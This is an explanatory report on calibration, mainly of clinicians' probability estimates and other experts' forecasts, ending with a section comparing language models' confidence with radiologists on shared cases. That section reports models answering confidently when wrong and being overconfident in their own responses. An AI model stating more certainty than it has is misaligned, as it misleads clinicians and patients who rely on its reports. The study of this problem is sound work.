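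The worst figure in Dawson's review comes from a study of pneumonia in an outpatient clinic. When the physicians put the chance of pneumonia at 90%, only 20% of the patients had it. Their estimates were much too high even though they were sensitive to how strongly the presence or absence of each symptom pointed to pneumonia, and appeared to take proper account of how common the disease was. The study dates from 1981 and appeared again as Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*.

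Fear of missing a disease may explain part of this. Dawson describes a bias in which doctors raise a probability because they would regret overlooking the disease. A doctor who says there is a 90% chance of pneumonia may partly mean that she intends to treat the patient for it. If so, her number combines how likely she thinks pneumonia is with how bad it would be to miss it, and anyone who reads it as a plain probability will misunderstand her.

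Doctors also have few chances to correct such estimates. They often don't order the test that would settle the diagnosis, because of cost, ethics or convenience. Dawson gives outpatient pneumonia as an example. This might partly explain why their estimates were better for heart attacks, since hospitals usually follow up suspicious chest pain with tests that give a clear answer. Dawson doesn't test that explanation, and the conditions differ in other ways.

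The most encouraging result comes from physicians' predictions of survival for seriously ill hospital patients. The more confident physicians were in a prediction, the more accurate it tended to be. Dawson notes that, by contrast, many other studies, both medical and non-medical, found little relationship between confidence and accuracy.

### Probabilities before and after a test

*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) examined whether test results bring practitioners' estimates closer to the truth. It surveyed 553 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care, again using written scenarios rather than real patients. The practitioners estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians had derived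 the correct ranges from published research.

In the table, each cell gives the practitioners' median estimate first and the range that the research supports second.

| Scenario | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (chest X-ray) | 80% / 25–42% | 95% / 46–65% | 50% / 10–19% |
| Breast cancer (mammogram) | 5% / 0.2–0.3% | 50% / 3–9% | 5% / under 0.05% |
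| Reduced blood flow to the heart (exercise stress test) | 10% / 1–4.4% | 70% / 2–11% | 5% / 0.43–2.5% |
| Urinary infection (urine culture) | 20% / 0–1% | 80% / 0–8.3% | 5% / 0–0.11% |

Every median is too high, and most are too far above the panel's ranges for disagreement with the panel to explain the gap. Any single range is debatable, particularly the one for pneumonia, because the imaginary patient had a fever, a productive cough and weak breath sounds in one lung.

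To find where the errors came from, Morgan and colleagues calculated how much weight the practitioners gave each test. The calculation uses odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. A test result multiplies the odds by a number called the likelihood ratio. Someone who raises their estimate of the probability of disease from 80% (odds of 4) to 95% (odds of 19) after a positive X-ray has used a likelihood ratio of 4.75, while the research supports a ratio of 2.57.

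Most of the error was present before the X-ray, though, so giving the X-ray its proper weight would barely have helped. A practitioner who started at 80%, or odds of 4, would multiply those odds by 2.57 and arrive at 10.3, or a probability of 91%. One who started at 33%, within the range the research supports, would have odds of 0.5 and arrive at 56%.

Practitioners made larger errors with the other tests. A positive stress test should multiply the odds of disease by less than 3, but the typical practitioner multiplied them by 21. A negative mammogram should cut the odds of breast cancer by at least three-quarters, but the typical practitioner didn't change their estimate.

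The survey also asked about a hypothetical disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. The median estimate of the chance that a person who tests positive has the disease was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people, 1 sick person and about 50 healthy ones would test positive.

The researchers also asked practitioners what they would do after a test result. After a positive stress test, 78.1% said they would treat the patient for heart disease, although the research put the chance of it at 11% or less. After a negative chest X-ray, 72.5% would still prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia. Wrong probabilities may not matter much if doctors don't use them when they treat people, and one participant said that estimating them "isn't how you do medicine". In AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners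 overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*, a critic named Larson argues that the real question is how wrong probabilities affect treatment, and that the researchers didn't ask it, although they did ask practitioners which treatments they would give.

Larson's criticism is stronger if it is that nobody observed what the practitioners did with actual patients. Treating a disease that is probably absent can also be reasonable if missing it is dangerous and the treatment is mild. The survey can't distinguish such caution from a mistaken belief that the disease is likely.

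### What autopsies reveal

An autopsy checks a diagnosis without relying on the tests the doctor chose. Cameron and McGoogan (1981) compared autopsy findings with the diagnoses on death certificates and with how certain the clinicians had been. The surer the clinician, the more often the autopsy confirmed the main diagnosis, but about a quarter of the main diagnoses that clinicians had certified as "fairly certain" were wrong.

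Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001), in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, concluded that clinicians' level of certainty could not predict what an autopsy would find. They reviewed the records of 270 patients who had died in one hospital's medical intensive care unit over two years, 126 of whom had an autopsy. The autopsies found errors that had probably deprived the patient of a chance of effective treatment in 8.7% of diagnoses made with complete certainty, 10.0% of those made with minor uncertainty and 10.5% of those made with major uncertainty.

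That conclusion is stronger than their numbers support, because certainty probably did carry some information about whether a diagnosis was completely right. The team's conference abstract, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001), reports that the diagnosis was fully correct in 60.3% of the completely certain cases, 40.0% of the slightly uncertain ones and 34.2% of the very uncertain ones. The abstract describes these differences as not statistically significant. But the percentages imply about 35 correct diagnoses out of 58, 12 out of 30 and 13 out of 38, and a standard chi-squared test of right against wrong on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.03. If the test keeps the two grades of error separate, the p-value rises to about 0.11.

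For the errors that mattered most, the rates do look about the same at all three levels of certainty. But the whole study had only 12 such errors, about 5, 3 and 4 at the three levels, so it could have missed a sizeable difference. Even when doctors were completely certain, about 1 in 12 of their patients had a missed condition that treatment might have helped.

Autopsy studies also leave out the patients who survived. When a doctor is confident and right, the treatment is more likely to work and the patient is less likely to die, so confident errors are probably more common among the dead than among patients in general. Hospitals don't choose patients for autopsy at random, either. In the intensive care study, the patients who had one were younger and had usually spent less time in the unit, and doctors' uncertainty seems to have prompted some of the autopsies.

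A meta-analysis of this literature, *Discrepancies between clinical and autopsy diagnosis*, states that nobody can identify the discrepant cases before the autopsy. This fits both studies if it is read as a claim about individual patients. Cameron and McGoogan found that certainty was a useful guide to accuracy across many patients, but a doctor who was "fairly certain" of a diagnosis still couldn't tell whether it was among the quarter of such diagnoses that were wrong.

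### Does experience help?

The evidence is mixed on whether experienced doctors know better than less experienced ones when their diagnoses are right. Friedman, Gatti and colleagues studied the question at three academic medical centres in *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?* (2005). They gave long case summaries to senior medical students, third-year residents (doctors still in specialist training) and faculty internists who had finished their residency at least two years earlier (*You think the diagnosis is correct*, Today's Hospitalist).

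Friedman's group measured the link between confidence and correctness with a rank correlation, on which 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was weak in all three groups, at 0.12 for the students, 0.10 for the faculty and 0.04 for the residents, and the residents' figure could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that the students' figure may have been the highest because the cases were so far beyond them that they knew they were guessing. On that explanation, the residents' figure was lower because they knew enough to find a wrong answer convincing.

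In that group's results, participants more often had low confidence in a correct diagnosis than high confidence in a wrong one. They were still confidently wrong in 17% of the cases.

Later work hasn't shown a clear benefit of experience either. Lakhlifi and colleagues found no effect of seniority on confidence or resolution, although their sample of 52 people was too small to rule out a modest one. In the survey by Morgan and colleagues, attending physicians, who have completed their training, had a median of about 11 years in practice, compared with a year and a half for residents. The attendings' estimates of the probability of disease before any test were somewhat closer to the research figures for breast cancer and heart disease. For pneumonia they were slightly further away, at 85% compared with the residents' 80%. The two groups' estimates were much closer to each other than to the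 research figures.

Aiyer and colleagues report that experienced clinicians seem better at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence accordingly. But experience and knowledge can have separate effects. Hautz and colleagues found that medical students' calibration improved with years of education but not with scores on a test of medical knowledge. Mamede and colleagues found no direct link between knowledge and calibration among residents.

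Experience may show more in what clinicians do after their first guess. In a study also included in Aiyer and colleagues' review, Krupat and colleagues found that experienced clinicians' initial diagnoses were no more accurate than those of less experienced ones, but the experienced clinicians were more willing to change their minds and ask for more information. These habits are valuable even if a calibration curve doesn't measure them.

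Experience did not reliably protect radiologists from misleading information. When Fawver and colleagues gave them a false patient history, it pushed both novices and experienced radiologists towards the wrong diagnosis, and their confidence stayed fairly high.

One likely reason practice doesn't improve calibration more is that doctors often never learn how a case ended. Fraundorf and colleagues point out that after a wrong diagnosis the patient may recover anyway, go to another clinic or die. If the patient recovers or goes elsewhere, the doctor may hear nothing more and count the diagnosis as a success. Years of this can make doctors more confident without making them better at telling when they are wrong.

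### What clinicians do with their confidence

Doctors act on their confidence at least some of the time. In the 2013 vignette experiment, the internists could ask for more tests, second opinions, referrals or reference materials before seeing the definitive result. Those who were more confident asked for fewer additional tests. Since confidence barely fell on the hard cases, it gave them little reason to order more tests where they most needed them. They did ask for reference materials more often on the harder cases.

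Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern among doctors caring for hospital inpatients, where lower confidence was associated with more tests. Clayton and colleagues found that better calibrated pathologists were more likely to request further tests when they were unsure. Aiyer and colleagues describe both results in their review.

In the outpatient clinic, physicians who estimated a higher probability of pneumonia were more likely to diagnose it and order an X-ray. Christensen-Szalanski found in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that most of them seemed to have a threshold probability above which they acted as though the patient had the disease. Acting on a threshold is rational, but the thresholds varied widely between physicians. Two physicians could agree that a patient had a 40% chance of pneumonia and still treat the patient differently. Perfectly calibrated confidence would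 not remove this variation, because physicians differ in how sure they need to be before they act.

Calman, Hyman and Licht found that doctors who were more certain of their diagnoses referred more patients to specialists. Perhaps a doctor has to be fairly sure what is wrong before she knows which specialist to call. A referral is not always a sign of doubt, and hospitals can't count on doctors to refer patients when they are unsure of a diagnosis.

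People who know they are unsure also don't always ask for help. In experiments that Fraundorf and colleagues review, participants who could skip questions mostly skipped the ones they would have got wrong. When the alternative was to consult another person or an outside source, participants' decisions followed their confidence less closely. Asking takes time, and it can make a person look incompetent to colleagues or superiors. A resident who doubts her diagnosis may still not want to wake the consultant at night.

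Confidence also affects what doctors tell patients. In the study *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer Near the End of Life*, physicians estimated how long each patient was likely to live and reported what they would tell the patient. They would have given their real estimate only 37% of the time, no estimate 22.7% of the time, and a different estimate, usually a more optimistic one, 40.3% of the time. The physicians who were least confident in their forecasts were more likely to prefer giving no estimate to giving a frank one, but so were the most experienced physicians. A patient therefore can't tell from a doctor's silence whether the doctor lacks confidence.

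Brezis and colleagues found that more confident doctors were less willing to admit mistakes. Their study measured an association, so it can't show whether confidence makes doctors defensive or some other trait causes both the confidence and the unwillingness. Either way, this unwillingness adds to the feedback problem, because a doctor who doesn't acknowledge an error is less likely to learn from it.

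### How far vignettes represent practice

Most of what researchers know about clinicians' calibration comes from written cases. These are cheap and let dozens of clinicians judge the same patient, but they remove much of what makes diagnosis difficult, because somebody has already examined the patient, picked out the relevant facts and typed them up. Yang, Thompson and Bland found that nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on written cases, so neither accuracy nor confidence measured on written cases applies directly to a ward.

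Lakhlifi and colleagues defend their use of vignettes by arguing that they resemble the emails and phone calls in which doctors ask each other for advice. They concede that their set may contain too many tricky cases, and that asking people to rate their confidence may change how they decide. Half of their headache cases were also urgent, a far higher share than most general practitioners see.

Scoring is also a problem when clinicians can list several possible diagnoses, as they could in 24 of the 77 studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed. If researchers count an answer as right whenever the list includes the true disease, clinicians can raise their measured accuracy by writing longer lists. In practice, a diagnosis also develops over hours or weeks, as test results arrive and treatments work or fail, but only five of the studies recorded confidence before the final diagnosis. This makes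 it hard to know how often clinicians begin with misplaced confidence and then correct themselves.

Studies of real patients avoid these problems but have others. Researchers learn the true diagnosis only for patients who had the right test, or who died and had an autopsy, and neither group is typical. Still, the outpatient pneumonia estimates came from a working clinic and were among the worst calibrated, so vignettes can't be the only cause of poor calibration. The heart attack estimates also came from real patients, and they were mostly well calibrated. The disease seems to matter at least as much as whether the patient is real, so a doctor's calibration score for headaches or pneumonia is weak evidence of how well she would judge her own reading of a chest X-ray.

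## Experts in other fields, and whether training improves calibration

Weather forecasters are the standard example of experts who know how often they are right. The US National Weather Service has included probabilities of rain in its public forecasts since 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American forecasting programmes and experiments that forecasters can give calibrated probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures.

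Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) report in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that the forecasters' Brier score for next-day rain was 0.13. But calibrated forecasters can't always tell wet days from dry ones. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* analysed human and computer rain forecasts from the same service and found them fairly well calibrated but somewhat lacking in resolution.

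### Intelligence analysts and volunteer forecasters

A team of Canadian intelligence analysts was also well calibrated when forecasting events such as wars and elections, which follow less regular patterns than the weather. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The internal versions of their reports gave each forecast a probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside the team recorded what happened.

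The analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 94% of the forecasts. Their Brier score was 0.074 (0.016 for miscalibration, minus 0.182 for resolution, plus 0.240 for uncertainty). Most of the miscalibration was underconfidence, meaning that events the analysts called likely happened more often than they had said, and events they called unlikely happened less often.

The analysts were more underconfident on the harder forecasts than on the easier ones. This is the reverse of the hard-easy effect, which suggests that their underconfidence didn't come from an easy set of questions. Vague forecasts are a more serious worry. About 16% of the forecasts had no number because their wording was too imprecise, and the experts couldn't clearly settle the outcome of about a fifth of the rest. When Mandel and Barnes counted the first group as 50% forecasts, the Brier score rose only to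 0.097, and when they gave the second group partial scores, it rose only to 0.090. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found good calibration and underconfidence again in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" instead of numbers.

A manager reviewed each of these forecasts, though, and colleagues often commented on them. National security officials who answered quickly and alone did much worse in a survey that the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman reported in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). He asked 1,894 officials, mostly military officers attending advanced courses, to estimate the chances that various statements were true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

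When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" to everything. They could partly tell true statements from false ones, since they gave higher probabilities to the true ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

The two groups differ in more than the time they took. Most of the officials surveyed weren't intelligence analysts, and a survey writer may favour surprising facts, as quiz writers do. Still, officials in the same broad line of work can be slightly underconfident in a reviewed report and badly overconfident in a quick survey, so calibration may depend on working conditions as well as on the task. A reviewer with a queue of drafts works in conditions closer to those of the survey.

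Amateurs can be well calibrated too. Moore and colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election. IARPA deliberately chose questions that were hard to predict. The volunteers were 65.4% sure on average and right 63.3% of the time.

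The volunteers were worst calibrated when they felt certain. Forecasts they made with 100% confidence came true 84% of the time, compared with 90% for those made with 95% confidence. They also had little idea which topics they were good at, since those who rated themselves more expert on a question were not noticeably more accurate or better calibrated on it.

### Experts who overrate their chances

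Lawyers are less well calibrated about their own cases. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) followed 481 lawyers who each had a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named a minimum goal for the case and estimated the probability of achieving at least that. The average estimate was 64%, and 57% of the lawyers achieved their goal.

The errors were larger at the ends of the scale. The 65 lawyers who put their chances at 45% or lower estimated 27% on average and succeeded 48% of the time. Lawyers who put their chances above 65% were overconfident, and the gap tended to grow with their confidence. Random error in the estimates can produce this pattern without any bias, so it may explain part of the pattern. It is less likely to explain the 7-point gap in the averages.

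Lawyers may find it harder to judge a case objectively when they are trying to win it. In experiments, students randomly assigned to one side of a legal dispute tended to overestimate the strength of that side's case. The same problem could affect researchers who run clinical trials. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, investigators gave their own trials an average 72.2% chance of closing on time, but only 13.4% did. They also gave their trials an average 59.6% chance of achieving the main result they were testing for, and 43.3% succeeded.

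Political experts have less control over the events they predict, but they were also overconfident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 of them for a study published in 2005. Moore and colleagues give their average overconfidence as 12 points. It was over 20 points for long-term forecasts within an expert's own field and about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside it. These two sets of forecasts differ in both field and time span, so comparing them can't show that expertise itself makes people overconfident.

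Finance chiefs did even worse. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) reported on ten years of surveys in which American finance chiefs predicted the stock market's return over the next year. The executives gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but the return fell within that range only 36% of the time. Weather forecasters answered a similar question in an experiment described in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974). The forecasters gave a range of temperatures and the probability that the day's high or low would fall within it.

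### Is feedback the explanation?

The usual explanation for such differences comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argued in 2009 that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the situations she judges contain regular patterns and she has had enough practice, with fast and clear feedback, to learn them. They were writing about whether intuitions are accurate, and they warned that feeling confident is a poor sign of being right. But people often apply the same two conditions to calibration.

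How regular a field is can only be judged roughly, but the six groups compare about as follows.

| Group | Regular patterns | Feedback | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Strong | Clear, within days | Good |
| Canadian intelligence analysts | Moderate | No systematic scoring | Good, but underconfident |
| Tournament volunteers | Moderate | Regular scores | Overconfident by 2 points |
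| Lawyers | Moderate | Usually clear, after months | Overconfident by 7 points |
| Political experts | Moderate to weak | Slow and often unclear | Overconfident by 12 points |
| Finance chiefs | Weak | Clear, after a year | 80% ranges correct 36% of the time |

The explanation fits the weather forecasters and finance chiefs well, but not the Canadian analysts, who were well calibrated without systematic feedback on their forecasts. The tournament volunteers received plenty of feedback, but were well calibrated from the start, and those with three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than those with one. Moore and colleagues think that feedback probably mattered, but concede that they can tell little from their data about why the volunteers did so well.

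Regular patterns aren't strictly necessary for calibration either, since expert A was perfectly calibrated just by stating her overall accuracy every time. An expert needs patterns for resolution, but to be calibrated she only needs to know how often she is right, and feedback is the obvious way to find out.

Accountability may explain some of the differences in calibration that feedback doesn't. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and other sceptical readers, while Tetlock's experts knew that their answers would be anonymous. The tournament volunteers appeared on public leaderboards. But the groups differ in many other ways, including feedback, the choice of questions and personal stake in the outcome, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of accountability.

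People can also receive clear feedback and fail to absorb it. After the lawyers' cases ended, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked them whether they had achieved their minimum goal, without reminding them of the goal they had stated. About 66% said they had, but only 57% actually had. Of the 208 lawyers who had fallen short, two-thirds were pleased with the result. A lawyer who wrongly remembers meeting her goal has little reason to lower her next estimate, which may be why lawyers with more than ten years of practice were no better calibrated than the rest.

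### What a reviewer learns about her mistakes

A weather forecaster always finds out whether it rained, even on days when she thought rain unlikely. A radiologist who reviews AI drafts usually gets much less feedback. If she signs a report that misses a nodule, she may hear about it only if the patient has another scan or becomes ill, and perhaps not even then. A bookkeeper who approves an AI's incorrect entry may hear nothing unless an auditor finds it.

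Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 reports, and 50 of them contain an unflagged error. The radiologist corrects 20 and signs the other 30. Over the next year, she learns of 3 of the errors she missed. Her actual catch rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%, but she knows of only 23 errors, so it appears to be 20 out of 23, or 87%. The AI also looks safer than it is, because she knows of only 3 of the 30 errors in the 980 drafts she signed unchanged.

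If she changed a correct draft by mistake, she would count it as an error caught unless somebody checked, which would further distort her view of her own accuracy. Like doctors who never hear how a case ended, she could grow more confident over the years without getting better at reviewing.

To get unbiased feedback, she would need someone to check a sample of the drafts she accepted as well as the ones she changed. From those checks she could learn how often the AI is wrong and how often she misses its errors, but not how well she judges her own unaided readings, since she would have seen the AI's answer before forming her own.

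### Can training help?

Training can improve calibration without improving resolution, as relabelling expert B's answers would. The trials below measured people's confidence in their own answers, and none tested whether training helped them catch mistakes made by other people or by an AI.

In the quickest training, which took two minutes, Friedman showed 689 randomly chosen officials a short explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been, including their calibration curve, at the start of some of his surveys. The officials who saw it had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who didn't (lower is better). This is a useful gain for so little training, but the trained officials would still have done better by answering "50%" every time, which scores 0.25. Each official took only one survey, so we don't know whether the effect lasted.

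The best evidence for a lasting effect comes from the forecasting tournament. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of online training or none. The training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where possible, and watch for both overconfidence and excessive caution. It also included a practice test with feedback.

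Training reduced overconfidence from 4.3 to 2.0 points among forecasters who worked alone, and from 2.8 to 0.7 points among those in teams. Most of the change came from lower confidence. Among the solo forecasters, average confidence was 1.4 points lower with training, and accuracy was 0.8 points higher.

The benefit showed no sign of fading over the roughly nine-month forecasting year, and it carried over to hundreds of new questions. In earlier laboratory studies, the effects of training had faded and hadn't spread far beyond the tasks people practised. In the tournament, the scores everyone kept receiving may have reinforced the training. All the questions were about world affairs, so the trial can't show whether the training would help someone read X-rays. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* cautions that even within intelligence work, a method that succeeds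 in a tournament may do less well in practice.

### Feedback and reflection in medicine

Trials with doctors and students have been less encouraging. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) gave 69 first-year general practice residents 12 difficult written cases. After each case, half of the residents compared their diagnosis with the correct one. The residents got only 42% of the cases right, so those who received feedback had many chances to see that they were wrong.

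Feedback didn't detectably improve their calibration. It seems to have lowered their confidence mainly when they were right. On a scale from 1 to 9, average confidence in correct diagnoses was 5.9 with feedback and 6.5 without it. For wrong diagnoses, the averages were 5.1 and 5.3. The confidence gap between right and wrong diagnoses was about 0.8 points with feedback and 1.2 without, which suggests that feedback may even have reduced resolution. Kuhn and colleagues separated right from wrong answers only after finding no overall effect, so this result needs repeating.

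An earlier trial by Nederhand and colleagues found that the same kind of feedback improved calibration on new cases, but those cases were easy. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the participants may have noticed that they were usually right and given high ratings from then on. Such ratings would match their accuracy on easy cases but overstate it on hard ones.

*Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) found that feedback improved interns' calibration, but largely by making them more accurate. The interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five possible answers for each. One group received no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and a third also received the correct diagnosis and an explanation of how to recognise it. Immediately afterwards, all three groups diagnosed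 10 new X-rays without feedback.

| Feedback on the first 20 X-rays | Accuracy on the new X-rays | Mean confidence (0–10) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5.7 | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 6.4 | 0.12 |
| Correct diagnosis and explanation | 68% | 6.4 | 0.19 |

If a confidence of 5.7 means 57%, the interns without feedback were overconfident by about 8 percentage points. The interns with feedback were about as accurate as they thought, or slightly more accurate. They were also more confident than the other group, so the overconfidence disappeared because their accuracy had risen more than their confidence.

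Staal and colleagues measured calibration with R², which shows how closely mean confidence and mean accuracy follow a straight line. R² rose with feedback but remained low. It doesn't measure calibration in the sense used here, because people who are all 20 points too confident could still have a perfect R². On the difficult X-rays, R² was close to zero in every group, though the test included only two such X-rays. The new X-rays showed the same five conditions as the practice ones, and the interns saw them right after practising, so the trial tested neither lasting effects nor transfer to other kinds of diagnosis.

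Deliberate reflection means going back over a diagnosis to look for evidence against it. This should reduce overconfidence if people neglect such evidence. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 61 final-year medical students in Brazil. The students diagnosed 12 pictures of skin conditions. For each picture, one group then listed the features for and against their diagnosis and each of two alternatives, while the other group searched for medical terms in a word puzzle. Both groups then gave a final diagnosis and rated their confidence in it.

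The students who reflected got 49.7% of their final diagnoses right, compared with 38.4% in the other group. Their first answers had already been better, at 46.0% compared with 40.5%, so reflection probably accounts for about 6 points of the 11-point gap. The researchers assigned whole classes to each condition in turn instead of randomising individual students, so the groups may have differed beforehand.

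Reflection did not clearly improve calibration. The students were overconfident by 15 points after reflecting and by 20 points after the puzzle, a difference that could easily be chance. On the harder pictures, the figures were 37 and 35 points. The students gave their final answers on the same pictures they had reflected on, so the trial couldn't show whether reflection taught them anything they could use later.

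Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues had tried a similar idea with the lawyers, asking some to list reasons they might fail before estimating their chances and others to estimate first. The average estimate was 64.3% in both groups, and 18 lawyers declined to give any reasons.

### Learning from a cautious AI

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment from November 2026 that used an AI system to teach calibration. In it, 300 people with no medical training looked at pictures of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each, then judged another 100 and saw an AI's answer after each. Finally, they judged more cells without help.

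The AI was right about 94% of the time, and the researchers displayed its answers in three ways. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. A second group saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, most of which were close to 0% or 100%. The third group saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, while the other two hardly changed. The reliability term of that group's Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041, which is roughly equivalent to narrowing the typical gap between stated and true probability from 25 points to 20. At the start, people gave extreme answers (10% or lower, or 90% or higher) almost half the time, although they were right on only about 70% of the cells. The well-calibrated AI also gave extreme answers, but it was right often enough to justify them. Someone who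 copied its level of certainty would have stayed overconfident.

People who saw the cautious probabilities were not clearly better at telling blasts from other cells. They seem to have become less certain in general, without learning which cells were hard. The final test was in the same session and used the same kind of picture, so it is unknown whether the improvement would last or carry over to other tasks. Trained experts might also respond differently from novices.

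The display that worked best for teaching understates the AI's accuracy, so it would be a poor guide to how far to trust the AI. The researchers recommend keeping the AI's calibrated probability available and disclosing any change made for teaching. Reading an AI's confidence is a separate skill from judging one's own.

### Correcting the numbers instead

If an expert's ratings are consistently off, an organisation can correct the numbers without training her. Mandel and Barnes tried this with the Canadian analysts, who were underconfident. They changed each 75% forecast to 90% and each 90% forecast to 100%, with matching changes at the low end of the scale. The typical gap between stated and true probability fell from 12.7 points to 4.6.

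The correction was tested on the same forecasts it was derived from, so it would probably do less well on new ones. It also turns "very likely" into "certain", which is risky to tell a government. Readers who have learned that a team is too cautious may already adjust its forecasts themselves, in which case the same error would be corrected twice. A hospital could correct a radiologist's confidence ratings in the same way, but only if it had a record of how often her past readings were right.

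## AI confidence measured against the human baseline

Researchers find out how sure a doctor is of an answer by asking her. They can measure a language model's confidence in three ways, which can give three different figures for the same answer.

Researchers can ask a model for its confidence, as they do with people, for example by telling it in the prompt to add a probability from 0 to 100. They can also use token probabilities. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and before writing each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) used these probabilities to test four models on the exam that decides which doctors get which specialist training posts in Spain. The researchers asked only for the number of the right option and recorded how probable each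 number was as the first token of the reply. If the number 2 had a probability of 60%, the model's answer was option 2 and its confidence was 60%. A third method is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in how the model writes, and count how often the answers agree. Eight identical answers out of ten would give a confidence of 80%.

The figures can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a model has learned a false rule that a certain rash always means measles. It will answer "measles" ten times out of ten, so its agreement is 100%, but it may state a confidence of 70% because medical writing tends to be cautious about rashes. Token probabilities also depend on wording. If a model divides its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing, neither phrase will have a high probability. If the model writes out its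 reasoning first, the final answer may have a probability close to 100% simply because the reasoning has already named it.

The confidence a model states also depends on how the researcher asks for it. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the design of the rating scale affects the numbers a model gives, so they don't reflect its uncertainty alone. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in answers presented as their own with their confidence in answers presented as the user's, and found that they were overconfident in their own.

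*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared all three methods on models marking answers. Stated numbers had the lowest expected calibration error, averaging 17 points, compared with 23 for agreement and 24 for token probabilities. The order may differ on other tasks. Most comparisons with people use stated numbers, because people can give those too.

### Radiologists and AI models on the same cases

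The closest comparison with experts is RadLE 2.0 ("Radiology's Last Exam"), from July 2026. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India gave 200 cases to 16 AI models and a panel of radiologists. Each answer came with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a high-confidence answer earned full points if right and lost the same number if wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero.

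The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Each case is worth up to 10 points, so changing about 23 of the model's confident errors to "I don't know" would close the 231-point gap, as would changing about 12 of them to confident right answers.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of any model, almost level with the radiologists, but it scored no better than Claude Fable 5 on the confidence-weighted index. Since it got nearly as many answers right as the radiologists, it can only have fallen so far behind them on the index by being less sure of its right answers or by losing more points on the cases it didn't get right. According to the study, several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often. The problem was worst among models with downloadable weights and models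 trained for medical use, which tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong.

The index is an inexact measure of calibration. If gains and losses match at every confidence level, anyone who is more likely right than wrong should claim the highest confidence, and anyone who is more likely wrong should say "I don't know". A radiologist with a 60% chance of being right gains 2 points on average by claiming full confidence (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If a middling rating that matches her actual confidence puts only 5 points at stake, she gains 1 on average. So the index mainly rewards people for telling the cases they will probably get right from those they will probably get wrong, and for claiming the highest confidence on the first group.

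The human score is also uncertain. The Decoder does not report the number of radiologists, or whether 988.7 is the average of their separate scores or the score of a joint answer. A joint answer would usually beat a typical radiologist working alone, and most hospital scans get only one reader.

The models' score also applies only to the models tested at the time. When the lab ran the first version of the test in September 2025, on 50 difficult cases, radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported 51% for the new Gemini model in its ordinary web version, and an average of 57% over three runs with more computing effort. Developers have released stronger models since July 2026, and the lab plans to keep testing new ones.

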